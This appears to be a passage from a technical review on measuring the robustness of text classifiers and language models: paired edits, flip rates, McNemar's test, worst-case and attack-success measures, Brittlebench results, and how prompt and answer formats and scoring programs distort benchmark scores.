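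The correct label here is undefined rather than reversed, so keeping the old one may not be a mistake. Gupta and colleagues argue that a reliable model should choose at random, but a person who had to label a scrambled review containing "dreadful" would sensibly pick "negative". RoBERTa's confidence is harder to defend, because its average probability for the label it chose fell only from 98.3% on ordinary MNLI pairs to 94.6% on the meaningless ones. Gupta and colleagues also found that models trained on scrambled sentences did almost as well on normal text, so the datasets may seldom require attention to word order.

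### Training for too much invariance

Researchers studying images had already named this problem. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) reported that image classifiers were both too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too invariant to relevant ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) then found that defences against excessive sensitivity made excessive invariance worse.

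Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, looked for the same trade-off in text. They trained BERT on MNLI with SAFER, a method that randomly replaces words with supposed synonyms so that the model learns to ignore such swaps. They then attacked the model in two ways. A synonym attack succeeds if the prediction changes. An antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the prediction stays the same.

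| Training | Clean accuracy | Successful synonym attacks | Successful antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER made BERT more like classifier A. On clean accuracy and synonym attacks alone, this would have looked like a clear improvement. The balanced method trains the model to treat synonyms as close to the original and antonyms as distant from it. It did better than normal training on both synonym and antonym attacks, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

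Some antonym swaps don't change the correct label, so the figures in the last column are probably too high for all three models. Chen, Ji and Evans took their synonyms from GloVe, a word embedding without counter-fitting, so training with SAFER may have led BERT to treat some opposites as interchangeable. If so, part of the damage came from a bad synonym list and not from invariance itself.

### Are the two kinds of edit comparable?

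A paired test is fair only if the edits differ in their effect on meaning and in little else, but often they also differ in size. A typo changes one character, while a crowd worker reversing the sentiment of a long review may rewrite a dozen phrases. A classifier that changes its answer whenever many words change would then seem responsive to meaning.

Testers can fix this by pairing each edit that changes the meaning with a similar edit that doesn't. If one edit replaces "wonderful" with "dreadful", the control can replace "wonderful" with "superb". This is sometimes possible even for single-character edits. In an example from Yang and colleagues, "I thank my mother, Anna, Smith and John", the speaker thanks four people, but only three if the first comma is deleted. Deleting the full stop instead also removes one character but doesn't change the meaning.

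The edits should also be equally fluent, which is hard to do automatically. Moradi and Samwald asked people to judge texts that a program had altered by negating verbs, deleting words, substituting synonyms or changing the word order. Only 12% still made sense and needed a new label, while 49% no longer made sense. If a classifier changes its answer on a garbled sentence, the tester can't tell whether the change in meaning or the garbling caused it.

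People write more fluent edits, but they tend to reuse the same words. When Kaushik and colleagues had workers make negative reviews positive, the words added most often included "great", "good", "best" and "amazing". BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The SVM scored 91.2% when trained and tested on edited reviews, but only 80.0% when trained and tested on originals. The edited reviews were apparently easier to classify from individual words, so a model could do well on them using little more than a short list of adjectives.

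Editors' habits also limit what their edits cover. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses what happens when a text contains several signs of its label and the editors change only a few, which is likely if they rely on simple patterns. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers, and the words the two workers changed overlapped by only about 25% on average. One edited version therefore shows only a small sample of the ways to reverse a review's label, and using several editors per item should capture more of them.

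Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, criticize minimal edits as simplistic and generate looser, more varied rewrites for training sentiment classifiers. These may be good training data, but in a test they make the problem of edit size worse. For testing, I would prefer small, simple edits with matched controls, plus a separate set of freer rewrites.

### Paired edits on newer models

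The BERT and RoBERTa scores above are too old to be used to estimate how current language models would do. Researchers have also applied the test design to other kinds of model. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses it on models that score how well a caption fits an image. It measures how far the score moves when the caption is paraphrased, and how often the original caption scores higher than one with the wrong object, colour or number.

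Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, used paired edits to test probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from a language model's internal activations. One group of probes was meant to score the opinion of the service in restaurant reviews. People had written versions of the reviews that reversed only the opinion of the service, and others that reversed only the opinion of the food. Klein measured how far each edit shifted a probe's score, as a fraction of the average difference in score between reviews with good and bad service.

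Among the most accurate probes, reversing the opinion of the service moved the score by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap, as it should. Reversing the opinion of the food should have had no effect, but it moved the score by between −0.10 and 0.89 of the gap. Some probes therefore had the opposite fault to classifier A, responding almost as strongly to the food edit as to the service edit. A test made up only of label-changing edits would have passed every probe. The worst cases were probes trained on data in which Klein had deliberately made the two opinions agree 90% of the time.

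Klein also included placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms and barely changed the scores. On the restaurant reviews, however, the placebo edits were smaller than the food edits, so they don't completely rule out edit size as part of the explanation.

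## Measures of robustness and their statistical errors

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative, and a tester then adds typos and runs it again. The results might look like this:

| | Correct with typos | Wrong with typos |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without typos | 740 | 60 |
| Wrong without typos | 50 | 150 |

Clean accuracy is 80% and perturbed accuracy is 79%. A researcher could correctly report the effect of the typos as 1%, 1.25%, 7.5% or 11%, depending on which common measure they used.

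### Accuracy drops and flip rates

The absolute drop is clean accuracy minus perturbed accuracy. The relative drop divides the result by clean accuracy:

$$\text{absolute drop} = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{pert}}, \qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{pert}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

In the example, the absolute drop is 1 point and the relative drop is 1.25%. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. A model that falls from 90% to 80% loses more points than one that falls from 50% to 42%, but a smaller share of its accuracy (11% against 16%).

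Papers often use a percent sign for both drops in percentage points and relative drops, so readers have to check which is meant. Romanou and colleagues say that edits lowered average performance by up to about 21%. The figure comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model whose accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when the program put five quotation marks at each end of the question. That is a drop of 21.6 percentage points, or about half of the model's accuracy.

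Neither measure corrects for guessing. On a balanced two-label task, random guessing scores 50%, so a fall from 90% to 70% is a 22% relative drop in accuracy but removes half of the model's advantage over guessing. A weak model's accuracy also has less room to fall, so a small drop may only mean that the model was already close to guessing.

The flip rate is the share of items whose predicted label changes:

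$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[f(T(x_i)) \neq f(x_i)\right].$$

The flip rate in the example is 11%, because 60 reviews went from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. These changes mostly cancel out in the accuracy drop. With more than two labels, the flip rate could be higher, since some of the 150 reviews that stayed wrong might have moved from one wrong label to another.

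Tran gives a real case of this cancelling. Replacing words with ones people often confuse them with barely changed any model's accuracy, yet it changed about fifty of each model's answers.

Like any invariance test, the flip rate ignores whether the predictions were right. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, describe a platform that ranks models on several measures at once. Its robustness score is the complement of the flip rate, meaning the percentage of predictions that stay the same after typing errors, scanning errors and changes to punctuation and capitals. These are some of the results for sentiment:

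| Model | F1 score | Unchanged predictions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 76.1 | 79.2% | 71.3 |
| BERT | 68.7 | 72.8% | 66.8 |
| FastText | 53.3 | 65.8% | 57.4 |
| Always the most common label | 35.9 | 100% | 57.9 |

The program that always gives the same label therefore gets a perfect robustness score. Half of the overall score depends on F1, and speed, memory, fairness and robustness make up the other half. Even so, the constant program finishes above FastText, whose F1 score is 17 points higher. Counting only the items that a model classifies correctly both times would remove this advantage.

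Ma and colleagues also describe their fairness measure as the number of labels that flipped, "i.e." the difference in accuracy. In the example above, 110 labels flipped, but the number of reviews classified correctly changed by 10.

### Whether a drop could be chance

Would typos also lower accuracy on another 1,000 reviews? The 890 reviews whose outcome stayed the same don't help to answer this. The evidence is in the other 110, and the usual way to weigh it is McNemar's test. Let $b$ be the number of items that went from right to wrong and $c$ the number that went from wrong to right. If typos break and repair equally many predictions in the long run, each changed item is equally likely to have gone either way, and the statistic

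$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-50)^2}{110} = 0.91$$

should usually be below 3.84. A value of 0.91 corresponds to $p \approx 0.34$, so an imbalance at least this large would turn up by chance about a third of the time.

An interval is often more useful than a p-value. The 95% interval for the drop is approximately

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{(b+c)-(b-c)^2/n}}{n},$$

which runs here from a rise of 1.1 points to a fall of 3.1. A tester who treated 80% and 79% as scores from two separate samples would get a margin of 3.5 points instead of 2.1, because that calculation ignores the fact that both scores come from the same reviews.

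The same one-point drop can also be strong evidence that typos lower accuracy. If typos had made 10 correct predictions wrong and no wrong predictions correct, the statistic would be 10 and $p$ about 0.002. Readers cannot tell these cases apart when a paper gives only the two accuracies.

McNemar's test is used to judge whether the damage from the typos outweighs the repairs. If the classifier always gives the same output for the same input, the typos caused all 110 changes, and no test is needed to establish that. A result of $p = 0.34$ is therefore no evidence that the classifier is robust. The test also accounts only for the uncertainty from the choice of reviews, and a different random seed for the typos would produce a different table.

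With enough items, even tiny effects become statistically significant. Romanou and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5 with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason before it answers. Over 83,870 questions, reasoning corrected 3,413 wrong answers and made 1,454 right answers wrong, a net gain of 2.3 points (McNemar statistic 788). The average loss from three kinds of edit also fell with reasoning, from 2.79 points to 2.38. This 0.41-point difference was significant too, but it would matter to few users.

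The six benchmarks together have far fewer than 83,870 questions, so the count probably includes clean and edited versions of the same question. McNemar's test assumes independent items, so repeated questions make the evidence look stronger than it is. This hardly matters with a statistic of 788, but it could make a borderline result look significant.

### Worst-case accuracy and attack success

A spammer doesn't pick typos at random. Someone who can try many versions of a message needs only one that works, so security researchers count an item as correct only if the classifier gets every permitted version right. With $B(x)$ as the set of permitted versions of $x$, including $x$ itself, worst-case accuracy is

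$$A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{x' \in B(x_i)} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x') = y_i\right].$$

Worst-case accuracy, the share of inputs a classifier labels correctly under every edit, can be much lower than its accuracy under the most damaging single edit. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 clean reviews correctly, and each of ten edits causes it to mislabel a different 20. Its accuracy is 98% under each edit, but its worst-case accuracy is 80%.

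An average over perturbed versions of a text is more informative for ordinary users, who don't search for the version that does the most damage. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, report both the average and the worst case. For the average, they make at least 100 versions of each text at each severity, calculate the share that the model labels correctly, and average this share over the texts.

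They then combine the severities into one score, starting with the heaviest and giving more weight to lighter edits, which are more likely to keep the meaning. If $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_n$ are the scores from heaviest to lightest and $V_1 = \theta_1$, then

$$V_t = \beta V_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, scores of 60, 75 and 88 give 77.75. Chen and colleagues advise a smaller $\beta$ for high-stakes uses, to give heavily altered texts more weight, but in the formula as printed, a smaller $\beta$ gives them less.

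#### Why a search gives only an upper bound

The set $B(x)$ is usually too large to test in full. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) allows one typo in each word, as long as the first and last letters stay the same. The four words "the movie was miserable" then have 431,842,320 versions, and an SST2 review has about $10^{97}$ on average.

Attack programs therefore search a small part of the set. The program that Jones and colleagues used goes through the text one word at a time, tries a handful of typos for each, and keeps the five most promising versions. If it finds a version that the classifier gets wrong, that item definitely fails. If it doesn't, a harmful version may still exist among those it never tried. For any search $a$, then,

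$$A_{\text{worst}} \leq A_{\text{attack}}(a),$$

and a better search can bring the right-hand side down but can't bring it below the true value. Certified methods work from the other side: they prove that no permitted version changes the prediction for some items, which gives a lower bound.

Jones and colleagues could measure the gap on their own system, which groups words that share possible typos and replaces each word with the most common member of its group. BERT therefore receives the same input for most misspellings of a word. For 66% of SST2 reviews, all permitted versions became identical. The researchers could then check every possible input, except for a tiny share of examples, which they counted as failures. The figures are averages over six tasks.

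| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the search | Exact worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | Unknown |
| BERT with a typo corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | Unknown |
| BERT with grouped words | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The search overestimated worst-case accuracy by 2.1 points on the grouped system. The error is probably larger on systems with more possible inputs to search. Jones and colleagues can still claim that the grouped system beats the typo corrector by at least 36 points, because the corrector's true worst-case accuracy can't be above 35.3%. They couldn't have claimed this from search results for both systems, since a higher score might only mean that one system was harder to search.

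Attack success rate is the share of initially correct predictions that an attack manages to change. If $A_{\text{attack}}$ counts initially wrong items as wrong, then

$$\text{attack success rate} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{attack}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

In the example at the start, 60 of 800 correct predictions became wrong, so the one-try attack had a success rate of 7.5%. Using the average figures above, the rate is 92% for BERT and under 4% for the system with grouped words. These rates don't account for the fact that grouping lowered clean accuracy by 10 points. Since a search can miss harmful versions, a measured success rate is a lower bound on the true one.

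All these worst-case figures are unusually sensitive to bad edits. For example, the typo rule above would allow "the best of the year" to become "the bust of the year". If each version of a text has an independent 1% chance of reversing the correct label, a perfect classifier tested on 100 versions of every text will have a measured worst-case accuracy of only 37%. In practice, the share of bad edits can be far higher. Chen and colleagues' annotators judged only 20.0% to 31.5% of the texts from three attack methods to be valid.

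### Ranges and the number of formats tried

Researchers who try several formats often report the range, which is the best accuracy minus the worst. Adding another format can widen the range but never narrow it, so the range tends to grow with the number of formats, even when all the formats are equally good.

Take 1,000 items, of which a model always gets 700 right and 100 wrong. The other 200 are borderline, and under each format the model has an even chance of getting each one right. Every format has an expected accuracy of 80%, and the actual scores vary around this with a standard deviation of 0.71 points. If the formats are independent, the expected ranges are approximately:

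| Formats tried | Expected range |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 2.2 points |
| 20 | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 3.5 points |

With the same model and items, a team that tried 100 formats would find a range more than four times as wide as a team that tried two would. Ranges are comparable only if they come from the same number of formats and similar numbers of items. The standard deviation across formats doesn't tend to grow with the number of formats.

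Picking the worst format and reporting its score on the same items causes the same problem. A simple remedy is to pick the format on half of the items and measure its accuracy on the other half. In this example, the expected accuracy on the second half would again be 80%.

### Splitting the variance

Brittlebench measures how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording and layout of the prompt. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model gets item $i$ right under condition $j$, and 0 otherwise. The conditions are the clean prompt and its edited versions. Let $p_i$ be the share of conditions in which the model gets item $i$ right, and $\bar{p}$ the average of $p_i$ over all items. Each result's distance from the overall average has two parts:

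$$Y_{ij} - \bar{p} = (Y_{ij} - p_i) + (p_i - \bar{p}).$$

Square both sides and average over all items and conditions. The cross term vanishes, because the distances $Y_{ij} - p_i$ add up to zero for each item. And since $Y_{ij}$ is always 0 or 1, the average of $(Y_{ij} - p_i)^2$ for an item is $p_i(1-p_i)$. This leaves

$$\underbrace{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}.$$

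The item part is large when the model reliably gets some items right and others wrong. The prompt part is large when the same item is right under some conditions and wrong under others. Here is the calculation for four items under four conditions, with $\bar{p} = 0.5625$:

| Conditions correct | $p_i$ | $(p_i - \bar{p})^2$ | $p_i(1-p_i)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.035 | 0.188 |
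| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.250 |
| 0 of 4 | 0.00 | 0.316 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5625 | 0.137 | 0.109 |

The total is 0.246, and the sensitivity share is 0.109/0.246, or 0.44. Romanou and colleagues get one figure per model by summing each part across all benchmarks before dividing.

The prompt part is an upper bound on the effect of the edits, because each prompt was run only once and language models can give different answers to the same prompt. If a model has an even chance of answering an item correctly whatever the format, it may well be right in two conditions out of four, and the formula will count this variation as an effect of the prompt. Running every prompt several times would separate the model's randomness from the effect of the edits.

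Another solution is to avoid sampling. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses labelling tasks in which the first token determines the answer, and reads the model's raw scores for the possible labels. It applies 200 edits of each type to each of 200 examples per task, so it can estimate the spread across edits much better than a test with one typo pattern can.

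#### Why a large share may not mean many flips

The sensitivity share depends on how much other variation there is, so a share of 50% doesn't mean that half of the answers are unstable. Suppose a model gets 990 of 1,000 items right both with and without typos, and the other 10 right in only one of the two versions. The prompt part is 0.0025 and the total is 0.0050, so the share is 50%, although typos affected only 1% of the items. In the example at the start of the section, typos affected 11% of the items, but the share is 17%, because 150 reviews were wrong both times and added to the item part.

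Guessing also raises the share of variance attributed to prompt sensitivity. A model that picks at random among four options gets different items right under each condition, so the variance due to items shrinks towards zero as the number of conditions grows, and this share approaches 100%.

This matters for Brittlebench's finding that the sensitivity share was about half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones. The share was also over half for two benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached similar competence on these benchmarks, so robustness now accounts for most of the differences. For GPQA and the smaller open models, I think guessing on hard questions is at least as plausible an explanation.

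Romanou and colleagues also point out that the calculation misses changes from one wrong answer to another, and that a harsher set of edits would raise every model's share. The shares are therefore useful for comparing models on the same edits, but they depend on the edits as well as the model.

### Brittlebench's results

The October 2026 version of Brittlebench tests eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks with 15 edits. The table gives the loss in points when the prompt contains no worked examples.

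| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
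| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the loss from the most harmful edit in its group, which can differ between models. Claude Opus 4.5 loses 6.5 points to runs of extra spaces, while GPT-5 loses 9.3 to typos. The word-level group has six edits and each of the others has three, so it has more chances to include a very harmful one.

Using the average instead of the maximum can reverse a comparison. Qwen3 32B has a larger maximum loss from a word-level edit than Claude Opus 4.5 (7.5 points against 6.5) but a smaller average loss over all six edits (2.5 against 3.2).

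The zeros in the last column are also misleading. All three kinds of paraphrase raised the scores of the two Llama 3.1 models by 1.8 to 3.2 points, but the table shows these gains as zero loss.

Word-level edits lowered every model's score by a similar amount, and larger models were not much more robust. Padding affected the open models far more than the commercial ones. On a smaller selection of benchmarks and edits, padding also lowered the scores of a Mistral 8B model by 17.7 points and Gemma 3 4B by 16.6. Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.9% with quotation marks, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so some of the loss may come from answers that the scoring program couldn't parse.

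GPT-5's results are strange because it lost at least 3.5 points under all 12 edits that weren't padding, including spaces around punctuation marks, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.2 points. Perhaps GPT-5 is sensitive to everything except padding, but such a uniform loss could also have a single cause in how the researchers ran or scored those tests.

Romanou and colleagues calculate 95% intervals by repeatedly resampling the six benchmarks with replacement. For word-level edits, the interval is 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5, so the difference between them is far from certain. For padding, the GPT-5 estimate is only 0.8 points but the interval is 0 to 10.9, presumably because padding did much more damage on some benchmarks than on others. The intervals don't account for variation in typo placement or between runs.

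#### Changes in ranking

Someone choosing between models may care less about the size of a drop than about whether the best model stays the best. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of $m$ models. If $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With six models, swapping two neighbours in otherwise identical rankings lowers it to 0.94. The effect is the same whether the two models' scores differ by 0.1 points or by 10.

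A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Six models form 15 pairs, and one swap is enough to count as a change, so the rate for any given pair can be lower. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation was 0.63 for padding with line breaks, 0.67 for quotation marks, 0.82 for typos and 0.91 for spaces around punctuation. With them, the correlation for typos rose to 0.95.

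Some of the swaps are large. Quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B's average over the six benchmarks from 78.5% to 62.0% and Qwen3 4B's from 75.7% to 68.5%, so the smaller model overtook the larger one. Typos didn't change the order of the averages. On single benchmarks, some of which have only a few hundred questions, models with close scores could also swap places by chance. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they can't say how often two runs of the same clean prompt would produce different rankings.

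### Labelling tasks and newer models

Brittlebench's questions mostly test knowledge and reasoning, and its two commercial models date from 2025. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) is closer to ordinary text classification. It tests 41 open models on sorting requests by what the user wants. It applies four edits to 500 requests from the MASSIVE dataset and focuses on the 28 models that scored above 30% on clean text.

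Typos lowered scores the most, and their effect varied the most between models. Swapping neighbouring words lowered scores by 2.2 points on average, removing punctuation had almost no effect, and lower-casing had no measurable effect. The last two results may be weak evidence of robustness, because MASSIVE's English requests are mostly in lower case with little punctuation, so these edits probably left many of them unchanged.

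Qwen2 7B had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, but typos lowered its accuracy by nearly nine times as many points as Qwen2.5 7B's. This ratio is unstable when the smaller drop is close to zero. If typos made one model misclassify 45 more requests and the other 5 more, three more or fewer errors by the second model would change the ratio from 9 to about 6 or 22. The study also used only one random set of typos. The conclusion that clean accuracy doesn't predict robustness to typos is safer than the figure of nine.

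Comparable results for commercial models released in 2026 seem scarce. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes GPT-5.4, with and without extended reasoning, but uses only 100 items from each dataset. With 100 items, an edit that made 10 correct answers wrong and 4 wrong answers correct would lower accuracy by 6 points, but McNemar's statistic would be 2.57 and $p$ about 0.11.

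Larger effects are still detectable. With chain-of-thought prompting, the older GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90% to 70% on 100 school maths problems after typos that swapped letters. Only 10 answers were wrong before the typos, so at most 10 can have become right and at most 30 can have become wrong. McNemar's statistic is therefore at least 10, and a drop this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

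## Prompt format, answer format and scoring errors

A prompted language model receives the text inside a longer prompt and writes out its label, so a change of format can affect three things.

| What changes | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| The text being classified | Kate Winslet is wonderful in this film | Kate Winslet is wonderfull in this FILM |
| The instructions around it | "Review:" before the text and "Label:" after it | "REVIEW -" before the text and "LABEL -" after it |
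| The form of the answer | One word | A JSON object with a single field called "answer" |

Changes to the input text test how well the model handles messy writing, while changes to the instructions test whether the tester's choice of layout affects the result. Changes to the required answer format test both whether the model follows rules about its output and whether the scoring program can read that output. Some edits combine these changes. For example, numbering the options 1 and 2 instead of A and B changes both the prompt and the expected answer.

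### A correct label scored as an error

Suppose the prompt asks for only a JSON object, such as `{"answer": "positive"}`. The model returns this object with the correct label, but puts a line of three backticks above and below it, as Markdown does for code. A scoring program that parses the whole output as JSON fails at the first backtick and records no answer, so the benchmark counts an error even though the label is correct.

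Mehta (2026) found in *Format Sensitivity Index* that Microsoft's Phi-4 began 85.3% of its outputs with backticks when the prompt asked for JSON without Markdown. Parseability, the share of outputs from which the scoring program can extract an answer, was only 2.8%, and accuracy was 0.7%.

Models can also misread answer templates. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, describes a template with a placeholder that four of ten models misinterpreted. Two of them returned mostly empty outputs, and one copied the placeholder. Removing the placeholder restored valid answers from all four. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports a similar failure on maths problems, where models told to answer in the form `\boxed{ANSWER}` wrote those exact characters.

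A program can also extract the wrong answer. In another case from *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, the program took the first option letter in a model's explanation, which put that model's score 48 points away from those of its peers. Parseability doesn't reveal this kind of error, because the program did find an answer.

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, asked Llama 3.3 70B to sort 200 news stories into four topics, with five worked examples in the prompt. Their original scoring program couldn't read 76% of the answers and gave an F1 score of 0.256. After they corrected the program, it couldn't read 2% of the answers and gave a score of 0.785.

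It is doubtful that the failures came from long answers with the label inside a sentence, as they claim, because the original program, as printed, searches for a label anywhere in the output and would have found it. The sample answer they quote also seems too long for their 20-token limit. The size of the correction is therefore uncertain until someone rescores the saved outputs. Even with the corrected program, the score was well below the 0.907 the same model achieved without worked examples, so unreadable answers don't explain the whole effect of the prompt.

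### FormatSpread

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how far layout alone can move a score. Their tool, FormatSpread, starts from a prompt format such as `Passage: <text> || Answer: <text>`. It breaks the format into descriptors ("Passage"), separators (the colon and space), slots for the text, and the string that joins the fields. A hand-written grammar then lists the permitted alternatives for each part:

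- Descriptors can be in lower case, in capitals or with initial capitals.
- Separators can be colons, dashes, line breaks and similar marks.
- Lists of options can use letters, digits or Roman numerals, with several kinds of bracket.

The wording of the descriptors, the worked examples and their order stay the same. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes to match. The grammar also excludes some unnatural combinations, such as a line break after each descriptor but none between fields.

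The tool then looks for the best and worst formats, and reports the gap between their accuracies as the spread. Testing 320 formats on 1,000 items each would take 320,000 model calls. FormatSpread saves most of them with Thompson sampling, a method that spends more tests on the formats that look most promising:

1. Give each format a probability distribution over its possible accuracy, centred on the accuracy of the original format.
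2. Draw one random value from each distribution, and choose the format with the highest value.
3. Test that format on a small batch of new items. After $S$ correct answers out of $N$, its distribution is $\text{Beta}(\alpha + S,\ \beta + N - S)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the starting guess.
4. Repeat until half the budget is gone, then spend the other half looking for the worst format in the same way.

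With 51,200 calls, this came within 1 point of the true spread, compared with 4 points when the tool divided the calls equally among the formats.

Sclar and colleagues tested 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. The abstract reports differences of up to 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, and a search over 320 formats found a spread of 87.6 points on one task for LLaMA-2-70B. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum 56. These figures aren't directly comparable because the spread tends to grow with the number of formats tested. Going from 10 formats to 20 would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

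No format was reliably good. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also beat it on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Using the same format for every model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

#### The same formats under two scorers

Sclar and colleagues scored answers in two ways. Probability ranking picks the valid label that the model gives the highest probability, so every item gets a valid answer. Exact prefix matching lets the model generate text and counts an answer as correct only if the text begins with the right label, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing.

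The median spread was 7.5 points with probability ranking and 12 to 28 points, depending on the model, with prefix matching. Changing one element of a format, such as a separator, shifted accuracy by at least 5 points in 11% of cases with ranking and 24% with matching. The scoring method therefore accounts for much of the apparent sensitivity to format, but some remains even when every answer is readable.

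In one task that shows how much the scorer can matter, the model had to say whether a passage involved a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. The two formats differed only in whether colons followed "passage" and "answer".

| Format | Accuracy, probability ranking | Accuracy, prefix matching |
|---|---|---|
| With colons | 4.3% | 61.2% |
| Without colons | 82.6% | 33.2% |

A tester would drop the colons when using ranking but keep them when using matching. The 4.3% is especially strange because a model that writes the correct label 61.2% of the time should usually give that label a high probability too. If both columns come from the same model, the ranking program may have looked up the wrong tokens, since removing a colon could change whether the model's next token is the label with a leading space or without one.

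Sclar and colleagues also measured an early form of parseability, the share of outputs that matched any valid option. Under prefix matching, its correlation with accuracy was between 0.64 and 0.76 for the LLaMA-2 models they tested and above 0.93 for the Falcon models. Formats that lowered Falcon's accuracy mostly did so by stopping the model from giving a valid answer.

### Is the sensitivity a scoring artifact?

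Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the templates differed in the wording of the instruction, the option labels and the way they asked for an answer. The study used two scoring methods. The conventional one, likelihood scoring, compares the model's probabilities for the options, as probability ranking does. In the other, the model writes an answer and another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decides whether it matches the correct one. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, only the four open models were scored with both methods.

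On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under likelihood scoring. The standard deviation across templates was 0.28 under likelihood scoring and 0.005 under the model judge. Model rankings also became more stable with the judge. For the same four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark.

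The templates may explain why likelihood scoring did so badly. One includes the instruction to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". If the scoring program compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token, it does so when the model is about to write "I". The lowest score, 25%, is what guessing among four options would give.

However, this comparison changes the task as well as the scorer. The model writes nothing under likelihood scoring, but when a judge scores it, it can write a full answer, perhaps after some reasoning. The fall from 0.28 to 0.005 is good evidence that likelihood scoring is unreliable with these templates, but it doesn't show how much variation a better scorer would measure in the same outputs.

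The benchmarks with written answers offer a cleaner comparison. On NarrativeQA, where models answer questions about stories, the conventional scorer counts overlapping words, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference is "50 years". Replacing this scorer with the judge raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.87. On MATH, a carefully written program that recognizes equivalent expressions scored 0.959 and the judge 0.965, so a language model isn't always necessary if the rules are good enough.

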